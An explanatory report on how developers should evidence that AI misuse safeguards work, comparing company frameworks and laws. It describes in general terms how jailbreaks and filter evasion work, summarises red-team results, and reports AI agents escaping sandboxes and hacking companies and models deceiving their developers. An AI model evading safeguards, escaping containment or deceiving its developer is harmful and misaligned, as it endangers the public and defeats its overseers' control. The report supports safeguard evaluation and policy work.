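# Evidence standards for AI safeguards: what a developer should know before relying on one

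## What does it mean to say that a safeguard works?

AI developers sometimes release models that could help a person cause severe harm, along with safeguards, which are measures meant to keep people from getting that help. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites these decisions as a sign that managing such risks has become more important.

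A developer is deciding whether to release a model that might be able to guide a user through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer also has a filter, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the ones about biological weapons. The safety team has tested the filter and tells management that it works. That isn't enough information to decide on a release, because "it works" could describe a filter that stops a curious teenager for an afternoon or one that stops a well-funded group for a year.

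### The kinds of safeguard

The filter is one of several kinds of safeguard, and developers usually combine them. In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself on examples until it declines dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the model, however, and a modest amount of further training can make it accessible again. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an AI developers' industry body's catalogue of safeguards and their limits, includes this weakness. Filters sit outside the model and check its inputs and outputs. An attacker can get past them by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Filters also block some harmless requests, and in biology these false positives often affect working scientists.

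With monitoring, the developer watches how an account behaves over time, looks for patterns such as repeated probing on one subject, and bans the user if they look malicious. Access limits apply earlier, by restricting who may use the model at all. A company can check identities, open the model first to a small group of known researchers, or block certain countries, though users can often evade a country block by disguising their connection.

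Agents, which are models that can act on their own by running code or using websites, also need containment. The usual method is a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agent from reaching the outside world. However, many agents are useful only if they have outside access, and sandboxes can fail. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

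A jailbreak, or bypass, is a technique that gets a user past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks produce only one harmful answer. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies differ on what counts as "most". Universal jailbreaks worry testers more because a weapons project would involve many questions. In red-teaming, testers look for jailbreaks on the defender's behalf by attacking the safeguard as a real adversary would. They imitate a threat actor, the kind of attacker the safeguard should stop, and describe it by its skill, money, time and access.

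### Five things the claim has to state

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading companies' models, has red-teamed safeguards for several years. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have examined, but they needed ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another. If "works" meant "nobody can get past it", none of these safeguards would work, despite that difference. To express such differences, a claim about a safeguard has to state five things.

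1. *The behaviour it prevents.* For one and the same model, the institute's experts took about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for a different category of harmful request. The claim also has to define what counts as a failure. A model may comply with a request and give an answer that is wrong, or that a novice could not follow, and for this reason the institute warns against reading compliance as risk.

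2. *The threat actor.* An undergraduate with a free weekend and a laboratory with state funding pose different problems for the same filter.

3. *The access the attacker has.* Access is part of describing a threat actor, but it changes results so much that it needs its own line. If the attacker can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), he can switch off any filter around it and cheaply train away its refusals. The institute's experts broke an open-weight model in 20 minutes, against five hours for a well-defended closed one.

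4. *The deployment.* A developer may run the same model in a chat application, through a programming interface and inside a partner's product, with different layers switched on in each. Companies also choose which of their systems get their best defences. A test in one setting is poor evidence about another, and it ages as attackers find new techniques.

5. *How often the safeguard may fail, or what a failure must cost the attacker.* Bengio and colleagues note in the 2025 update that attackers given ten tries still succeed about half the time with prompt injection, the feeding of specially built inputs to a model to get round its safeguards. The number of tries matters as much as the rate. If every try had the same independent chance, a safeguard that held against half of all attackers for ten tries would hold against about one in a thousand for a hundred. Real tries are neither equal nor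 independent, but a failure rate without a number of attempts still has no clear meaning.

The first step in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is to turn a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguard prevent users from being able to do so. The institute advises developers to add the threat actors and assumptions at this step.

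Changing just one of the five can require quite different evidence. Suppose the developer makes this claim about its filter: *in the public chat application, a person with no experience of attacking AI models and one week to spend will not get usable instructions for making a listed pathogen.* To test it, the developer could pay such people to try for a week and have biologists grade what they obtain. It would also have to try every jailbreak already in circulation, since a novice could copy one he couldn't have devised himself.

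If the claim were about *a small group that includes experienced jailbreakers* instead of a novice, and otherwise stayed the same, the week with the novices would give it almost no support. The developer would need skilled attackers who study the filter's reactions, adjust, and build new techniques.

The institute's own results illustrate the difference between the two claims. It tested safeguards against biological misuse on two systems released six months apart. On the older system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the model then complied with 98% of the harmful requests. On the newer one, an expert had to develop a complex new attack, which took over seven hours and got the model to comply with 89%. That second result would refute a claim about experienced jailbreakers. A claim about novices could still be true, because the institute expects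 that a novice would take far longer, though it reports no measurement of this. Even then, the claim would hold only until somebody published the attack.

### Efficacy and sufficiency

Suppose the developer has filled in all five parts, tested well, and found that the filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts by the named threat actor. That figure describes the filter's efficacy, or how well it performs. (OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, uses the term "safeguard efficacy assessment" for such a study.) The filter is sufficient if the risk that remains, called the residual risk, is low enough that the developer and the public should accept it.

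Whether a safeguard is effective enough depends largely on the model's uplift, which is how much the model improves an attacker's chance of success over the tools he already has. If the model adds little to what a search engine offers, the attacker gains little from the one attempt in a hundred that gets through. The UK AI Security Institute has measured greater uplift than that. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed, and a feasible plan is still some way from a finished virus. But with uplift of that order, even one successful attempt in a hundred matters, particularly when the attacker can keep trying.

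Whether a safeguard is sufficient also depends on what the developer wants it to do. The institute argues that safeguards on the leading models will not prevent all misuse, because building a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper and someone will eventually release an equally capable one without protection. It argues that good safeguards can still give governments and laboratories time to prepare. A filter that will eventually fail may be sufficient for that purpose, but not for ensuring that no one ever gets the information.

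Testing alone cannot determine whether a risk is acceptable. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues find that companies' safety frameworks lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or connecting a model's capabilities to it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Some developers now write out their reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

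### Two tests that err in the same direction

The developer first has to ask the capability question, whether the model could do serious harm at all, because the answer determines how much the safeguard has to achieve. The safeguard question is whether anyone in the named group can get harmful help from the model despite the safeguard. Developers need separate tests for the two, since a high score on one predicts little about the other. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In the institute's experience, a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company has put into it.

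To measure what a model can do, testers have to draw out its full ability through better instructions, tools, extra training or repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. They normally use a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests, because a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of ability. To test whether the safeguards work, they put them back and try to get past them.

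Both kinds of test make a system look safer than it is when they are done poorly. Testers who elicit a model's capabilities badly get low scores, and a red team that attacks a safeguard badly finds no jailbreak. The institute's results include an example of each. Its staff spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold (the instructions and tools through which it acts), and the success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, though the underlying model had not changed. And a red team that had given up on the newer of the two biology systems after six hours would have reported no jailbreak.

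The two errors can also reinforce each other. A developer that underestimates what its model can do will see less need for a strong filter, and may then test its weak one only lightly. A company in a hurry can get the results it wants from both tests by doing less, because it will probably find fewer dangerous capabilities in the model and fewer flaws in the filter.

Testing can also overstate risk. A model may do better on benchmarks than it would in practical work, and a red team may count an answer as a success even though it would mislead an attacker. But those errors come from how testers choose tasks and score results. A shortage of skill, time or access can only make the risk look lower. A working jailbreak is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure to find one. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues say of risks in general that a red team's failure to find any does not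 mean the risks are low, because faults often escape detection, especially when the team has limited access or resources.

### How little the record shows so far

Little data exists on how safeguards perform against real attackers, so a developer has to depend more on its own tests. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe important gaps in the evidence on how well technical safeguards work in the real world, and attribute them partly to the pace of the field. Companies replace models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data, and attackers change their methods in the meantime. The field also has few shared measures for comparing safeguards. Even the figure for prompt injection, among the clearest numbers in the update, comes from developers' own reports of deliberate attacks on their models, so it cannot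 be used to work out how often real criminals try or succeed.

The 2026 report, published three months later, again finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, and notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. But it also finds that attacks succeed less often than they did, and that companies more often combine safety training with several layers of filters. It warns that effective safeguards do not ensure safety by themselves, because developers may not adopt them or may implement them badly. Its evidence predates December 2025, so it does not cover the escapes from containment in summer 2026.

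The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also declines to say in its catalogue of safeguards which combination is best, explaining that measuring their resistance to new attacks is still a matter of research. A developer preparing to release a system with a filter therefore has little outside experience to draw on, and most of its case has to rest on tests that it runs or commissions itself.

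## What evidence do company frameworks and laws require?

A developer that wants to know how much testing is enough can consult AI companies' own safety frameworks and the laws that governments have started to build on them. Most of these documents tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards, but they differ in how clearly they describe failure. For each one, it helps to ask what evidence would show that the safeguard isn't good enough and that the release has to wait. If no test result could delay the release, the rule requires little evidence, even if it lists many tests.

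### How OpenAI decides that a safeguard is enough

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps from identifying a danger to deciding whether to release a model. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In each area, OpenAI defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it meaningfully helps novices with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole production cycle through connected equipment without a person. OpenAI says it will not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of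 severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

Suppose the developer with the biology filter followed OpenAI's procedure. Its safety team would first list the plausible ways this release could lead to the harm. A novice might ask for instructions directly, copy a jailbreak from the internet, or spread questions over several accounts. For each route, the team would then choose safeguards that block it, perhaps refusal training and the filter for the direct request and the copied jailbreak, and account monitoring for the scattered questions. Finally, it would choose how to measure each safeguard's efficacy and set an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard has to reach.

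The threshold determines whether the filter fails a test. If the team required the filter to withstand 40 hours of work by an experienced jailbreaker, and one broke it in six, the filter would have failed by the developer's own standard. But OpenAI gives no values for these thresholds and no rule about how strict they should be. It also doesn't require the team to set them before testing starts, so a team could choose a threshold that the filter passes after seeing the result.

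OpenAI is stricter about capability tests than about safeguard tests. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a dangerous capability, and its testers must use the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Its framework contains no comparable instructions for the people who attack the safeguards.

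The team's findings go into a Safeguards Report, which must match each route to harm with its safeguards, detail how well they work, assess the residual risk, and list any notable limitations. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reads it together with a report on the model's capabilities. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A separate clause on marginal risk lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

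The group can then declare itself confident in the safeguards and recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes. So OpenAI has a formal way to say "no", but it doesn't define "sufficiently minimize". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. Those requirements concern the reports and who reviews them. They don't set a maximum probability of harm or a minimum amount of testing.

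A "no" from the group is also only advice. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates) appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. It can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, which is a real check, but the framework sets no evidence standard for either.

OpenAI expects that most releases will need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because it can reuse what it tested before. That seems reasonable for a small update, but it is riskier when the product changes. The framework partly addresses this risk by requiring a new assessment if a significant change means the old report no longer reasonably applies. It gives added fine-tuning and the release of weights as examples.

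The second version of OpenAI's framework did drop one method that OpenAI now calls flawed, which was rerunning capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on. Capability tests ask their questions directly, so if the model scores low because it refuses, the developer learns how it responds to direct requests but almost nothing about how it responds to someone trying to get around its safeguards.

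### The tests OpenAI suggests for malicious users

In an appendix, OpenAI lists tests that could support three claims about malicious users. Each plausible known route to severe harm has to be covered by at least one of these claims.

The robustness claim is that users can't get dangerous help from the model, for example because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks. OpenAI suggests testing this by having people and programs attack the model and measuring their "success per resources", or how much they achieve for the effort they put in. This measure is sensible because it would distinguish between the two biology systems that the UK AI Security Institute broke, one in ten minutes and the other in seven hours. But OpenAI doesn't say how skilled the attackers should be, how many hours they should get, or how much effort success must take for the safeguard to pass.

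The other suggested evidence for robustness leaves similar gaps. OpenAI could count the jailbreaks that monitoring and outside reports found in earlier releases, though a low count might only mean that the monitoring missed them. It could also use jailbreak benchmarks, or bounties that pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. A bounty that produces few jailbreaks is hard to interpret without knowing the prize, the time limit and who took part, and the framework sets no minimum for any of these.

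With usage monitoring, OpenAI accepts that the model may sometimes give harmful help, and claims that it will catch the user in time. The suggested tests include:

- red-teaming each monitoring and review system, to measure its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and its recall (the share of real misuse that it notices);
- checking how quickly human reviewers are supposed to act, and how quickly they have acted in the past;
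- timing how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak;
- having red-teamers try to create a given number of accounts without detection.

All of these produce numbers, but OpenAI doesn't say which numbers would be good enough. The claim is that monitors will stop misuse before it reaches "an unacceptable scale of harm" and within "an acceptable time frame". Banning an attacker after a day may be soon enough if his project needs months of questions, but it is too late if he needs only one answer. The required speed therefore depends on the threat, and OpenAI would have to work it out in the Safeguards Report.

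A company that relies on trust-based access claims that the people who can use the model will not misuse it in a way that risks severe harm. To support this claim, it might check identities, sell only to customers it knows, and stop banned users from coming back under new names. The only test OpenAI lists for this claim is to widen access step by step and watch carefully for abuse. It doesn't specify how many users to admit at each step, how long to watch, or how much abuse should stop the expansion. This is the weakest evidence of the three. The first users are usually the most trustworthy, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how later ones will behave, and a patient attacker would also behave well at first. The test also depends on how well the company's monitoring detects abuse.

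OpenAI calls all of these assessments "potential" and warns that they are not a checklist. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, makes the same point. A developer could comply without running any of the listed tests if it satisfied the advisory group some other way. The appendix has a parallel list for a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own initiative, and those claims need different evidence. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judges the new version clearly better than the old one, but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because the safeguards sections generally don't mention a level of assurance.

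OpenAI could require each Safeguards Report to state the testers' skill, their hours and the pass mark, with all three set before testing begins, even if its framework doesn't set one pass mark for every release. The argument against a single mark is that attack methods change quickly, products differ, and a mark that suited a chatbot in 2025 might not suit any product a year later.

Outsiders have few ways to find out whether a particular report did so. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on models beyond the High threshold, but it may redact or summarise that information. It will bring in outside testers to attack the safeguards if it decides that a release warrants this and good testers are available.

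### Has OpenAI replaced the framework?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework contained no safeguard standard for Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it would halt development of any Critical model until it had specified a standard, and that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company said it would "evolve" its framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating but still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. The safeguards for this level appeared in the announcement itself.

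In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices. In November, OpenAI was still using its old levels. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a second model received the top one. Later that month, OpenAI published another account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

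Version 2 therefore still seems to be in force, with newer practices described in separate blog posts. If so, OpenAI reached Critical before making the update it had expected to make first. A company can change a blog post more easily than a framework with a formal review process, and outsiders have to piece together the current evidence standard from several places.

The August post contains one rule much more specific than anything in the framework. If monitoring raises a top-priority alert about a model in training or testing, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers the company's own research, not the public's use of its products, but it shows that a developer can set a time limit and require a pause when doubt remains.

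### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to defining what counts as failing a test. The company applied its ASL-3 deployment standard to models that might help people make biological weapons. The standard required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get information from the model that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. The company also had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks fast enough, and to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted level of risk.

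A developer would fail this standard if a red team with a realistic budget repeatedly obtained a working protocol that it couldn't have found in a textbook or through a search engine. A single lucky answer would probably not count, because of the word "consistently". People could still disagree about what is realistic, how unlikely "highly unlikely" is, and how large an increase counts as great. The standard also doesn't specify how many testers or hours of testing would make a good result believable. Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording shows what the company required of itself when it released its first ASL-3 models, which may differ from what it requires now.

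The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. Once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels for misuse, staff develop safeguards, test how robust they are, and write the safety case. The company may make the model generally available only after a corporate governance body has found the argument adequate. This process makes clear who decides and requires written reasoning, but two reviewers could follow it and still disagree about the same red-team results.

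All three companies thus leave the decisive judgement to people inside the company. The study with the 65 criteria found the frameworks weak more generally. The twelve companies it graded had overall scores from 8% to 35%, and almost all of them lacked a quantitative limit on the risk they will tolerate. Without such a limit, it is hard to derive a pass mark for a safeguard, because nobody has said how much risk the safeguard may leave. The scores depend on the study's choice of criteria and weights. They also measure what companies wrote, so a company may test more or less thoroughly than its score suggests.

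### What public rules add

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets the most direct requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A signatory must define in its own framework when a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and may go ahead only if the risk meets that definition. Its safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. It must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for going ahead would no longer hold.

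Under that last duty, a signatory has to write down what would make the answer "no". For the biology filter, it might state that its case fails if a novice can get through with a published jailbreak, or if a new model version gives much better laboratory advice. The company still chooses the conditions and the acceptable level of risk, so it could make both lenient. But it has to justify its choices to the EU's AI Office, which is more than its own framework would normally require.

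The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on AI misuse is so far voluntary. The second public draft, NIST AI 800-1 (January 2025), recommends that developers measure the risk of misuse and make sure they have managed it before release, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

American states have passed binding laws, beginning with California. *California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework that "describes how" it approaches ten matters, including applying safeguards, reviewing before a release whether they are adequate, and using third parties to assess how well they work. The law doesn't specify how well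 the safeguards must work or what kind of test would show that they do.

The words "comply with" still give the law some force, because they turn a company's own promises into legal duties. A developer would break the law if its published framework required every filter to survive 100 hours of expert attack and it then released a model whose filter had failed after 20. If the framework promised only to reduce risk "sufficiently", it is hard to see which test result would break the law. A company that sets a precise pass mark therefore takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Companies can also change their frameworks later, as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

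The law gives outsiders some evidence. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must then keep the unredacted text for five years.

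The duty to report incidents produces less evidence about safeguards. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 involves either actual harm, such as a death after someone steals the model's weights, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If researchers found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons that nobody had yet used to hurt anyone, the developer would have no duty to report it as a critical safety incident.

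California's law covers smaller harms than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The new document describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

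New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, specifies who has to publish what but leaves the quality of the evidence to the developer. According to Pozza, Scott and White, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor had criticised the original bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought it into line with California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. New York's Department of Financial Services might still set a standard for evidence, since it has broad power to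 make rules under the act.

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, is the only one of the three state laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published material.

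Law firms differ in how they describe the audit's scope. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an "audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied". Skadden says the audit also covers the company's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as "examining model risks and mitigations". The wording DLA Piper quotes favours the narrower reading, that the audit checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks.

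On that reading, the auditor checks whether the company kept the commitments in its framework, and those may be modest. A company that committed to ten hours of red-teaming would pass after doing ten, even if an eleventh would have broken the filter. The audit is still useful because it could expose tests that the company claimed but never ran, or bad results that it left out of its public summary. According to Crowell & Moring, the developer must also publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days.

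According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois's audit requirement starts two years earlier.

Some outside assessment has begun without a law requiring it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four organisations deep access to its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. With that access, the assessors may find failures that a public red team would miss. But agreeing to outside assessment does not in itself set a result that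 would stop a release.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing it of failing to adequately secure and monitor its testing before its models attacked Hugging Face. The claims are based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide, without an agreed standard, what safeguards would have been adequate.

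InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed a common rule requiring companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

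| Rule | Status | What could produce a "no" | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Company policy | A safeguard misses its efficacy threshold, or the advisory group is not confident; leadership decides | None set; thresholds have no published values |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 deployment standard (2025) | Company policy | Realistic attackers consistently get help that greatly increases their ability to do harm | Described in words, without numbers |
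| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Company policy | A governance body finds the safety case inadequate | None set |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, tied to binding law | The risk fails the developer's own acceptance criteria | The developer must set and justify it |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Voluntary advice | Nothing binding | None set |
| California SB 53 | State law | The developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it | None set; duty to describe and comply |
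| New York RAISE Act | State law from January 2027 | Much as in California | None set; a regulator can make rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law; audits from 2028 | An auditor finds that the developer did not comply | None set; duty to undergo an audit |

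## What should be specified before testing starts?

No framework or law described so far sets a numerical pass mark for a safeguard, so the developer has to set its own, and it should do so before the first test. Otherwise it can, perhaps without meaning to, choose the pass mark, the threat actor and the definition of a break to fit the results. OpenAI's framework would allow this for the pass mark.

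One of Anthropic's tests illustrates how much the definition of a successful attack matters. The company invited the public to attack an early version of its filter and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the filter on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. On most questions, the successful answers were also less detailed than those of a helpful-only model, which has no such protection. A safety team could report this as 339 breaks, as four, or perhaps as none if it counted only answers as good as the helpful-only model's. Four was the right count for this test because Anthropic had set all eight questions as the task. A company that defined success after seeing the results could have chosen which of these numbers to report.

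The developer can just as easily redefine the threat actor after the test. If a tester breaks the biology filter in six hours, the developer can reply that the tester was more skilled than anyone the filter was supposed to stop. That may be true, but nobody can tell unless the team wrote down beforehand whom it wanted to stop. Writing down the claim also protects the developer, because a critic can't present one bad answer as a failure if the claim was about universal jailbreaks.

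### The UK institute's five steps

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a procedure for writing all this down. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* has five steps and comes with a short template, a list of questions for developers to answer about their own safeguards. The steps, under the institute's own headings, are:

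1. *State Safeguard Requirements.* As described earlier, the developer writes down the requirement, the threat actors and its assumptions.
2. *Establish a Safeguards Plan.* The developer describes every safeguard it will use. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, and access safeguards keep threat actors out altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time. The procedure doesn't cover security against theft of the model.
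3. *Document Evidence of Sufficiency.* The developer collects evidence of how well the safeguards work.
4. *Establish a Plan for Regular Assessment.* The developer decides how it will keep checking the safeguards after release, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. *Decide Whether the Evidence and Assessment Plan are Sufficient.* The developer combines everything into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

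For the third step, the institute suggests several types of evidence, including red-teaming of the whole system or of single components, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks by other AI systems. Combining them makes sense because they have different weaknesses. Human red-teamers can change their approach when the filter blocks something, but they have time for only a few topics, whereas a fixed set of prompts can cover hundreds. Tests of single components can miss gaps between components.

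The institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered, and it wants the developer to share its final justification with them later for criticism. It also favours publishing a version of that justification, redacted if necessary. Known gaps, such as untested languages or file types, fit best next to the assumptions in the first step, where a reviewer will see them before the results.

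A developer could follow the five steps and still set its pass mark too late. The AI Security Institute's sample requirement about cyberattacks contains no number, so a team that wrote only this much would set the mark in the fifth step, after seeing the results. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this problem by arguing that developers who set thresholds on measured effectiveness can make transparent decisions about release.

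### How Anthropic answered the same questions

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards is a real example of such a document. Anthropic wrote it to meet a requirement of its own Responsible Scaling Policy, but the report covers the institute's five steps in nearly the same order. Anthropic had turned on the ASL-3 measures for Claude Opus 4 while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

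Anthropic's policy requires the safeguards to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic takes this to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use such a weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It acknowledges that stricter readings are possible. Outsiders can compare its reading with the public policy. But Anthropic published the reading and the results in the same document, so outsiders can't tell whether it settled on the reading before it had the results.

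Anthropic says it set no numerical threshold because nobody has established how likely an AI-assisted attack is, so nobody can say with confidence how much risk the safeguards leave. This is a good reason not to promise a probability of catastrophe, but a much weaker reason not to specify how many hours of attack a filter should withstand, since a developer can measure that without knowing how many attackers there are. A 40-hour threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and meeting it wouldn't prove the remaining risk acceptable, but outsiders could at least check whether the filter had met it.

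The threat actors are people or groups with a basic scientific education. Anthropic describes seven ways they might get help. The most important, in its view, is a universal jailbreak that anyone can find on the internet. Others include finding a jailbreak themselves, buying one, abusing an exemption meant for trusted customers, and stealing the model's weights. To support its choice of threats, Anthropic names experts it consulted, including some from Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It keeps the details of the threat models internal, so an outsider can't check this entry beyond the names.

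Anthropic's main assumption is that such people would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It admits that this could be wrong, because a non-expert might get a good plan in a short time and then carry it out without AI. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis and says that its protection against them is weaker. This gap is large because, if a few answers are enough, an attacker doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and the number of universal jailbreaks is a poor measure of the danger. Outside biologists can argue with the assumption, but they can't see its basis without the internal threat models.

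For the strength of the filter, Anthropic offers several kinds of evidence:

- In the public challenge, each of the four people who answered all eight questions needed at least 33 hours, and on average they needed 50. In an earlier study with 405 invited testers and more than 3,000 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak that gave answers close to the unprotected model's in detail. Anthropic warns that both tests used earlier filters, and that the filters in its products are smaller and may be weaker.
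- The new filter blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the older filter. But nobody had adapted these attacks to the new filter.
- It blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public benchmark on hazardous knowledge, and 100% of those from an internal study about planning an attack. Anthropic didn't expect 100% on WMDP, because its creators left out the most dangerous questions.
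- People also attacked the new filter before release and found several jailbreaks, most of which gave much poorer answers than the unprotected model. Anthropic says it has fixes for all of them, but doesn't say how many hours the testers spent.

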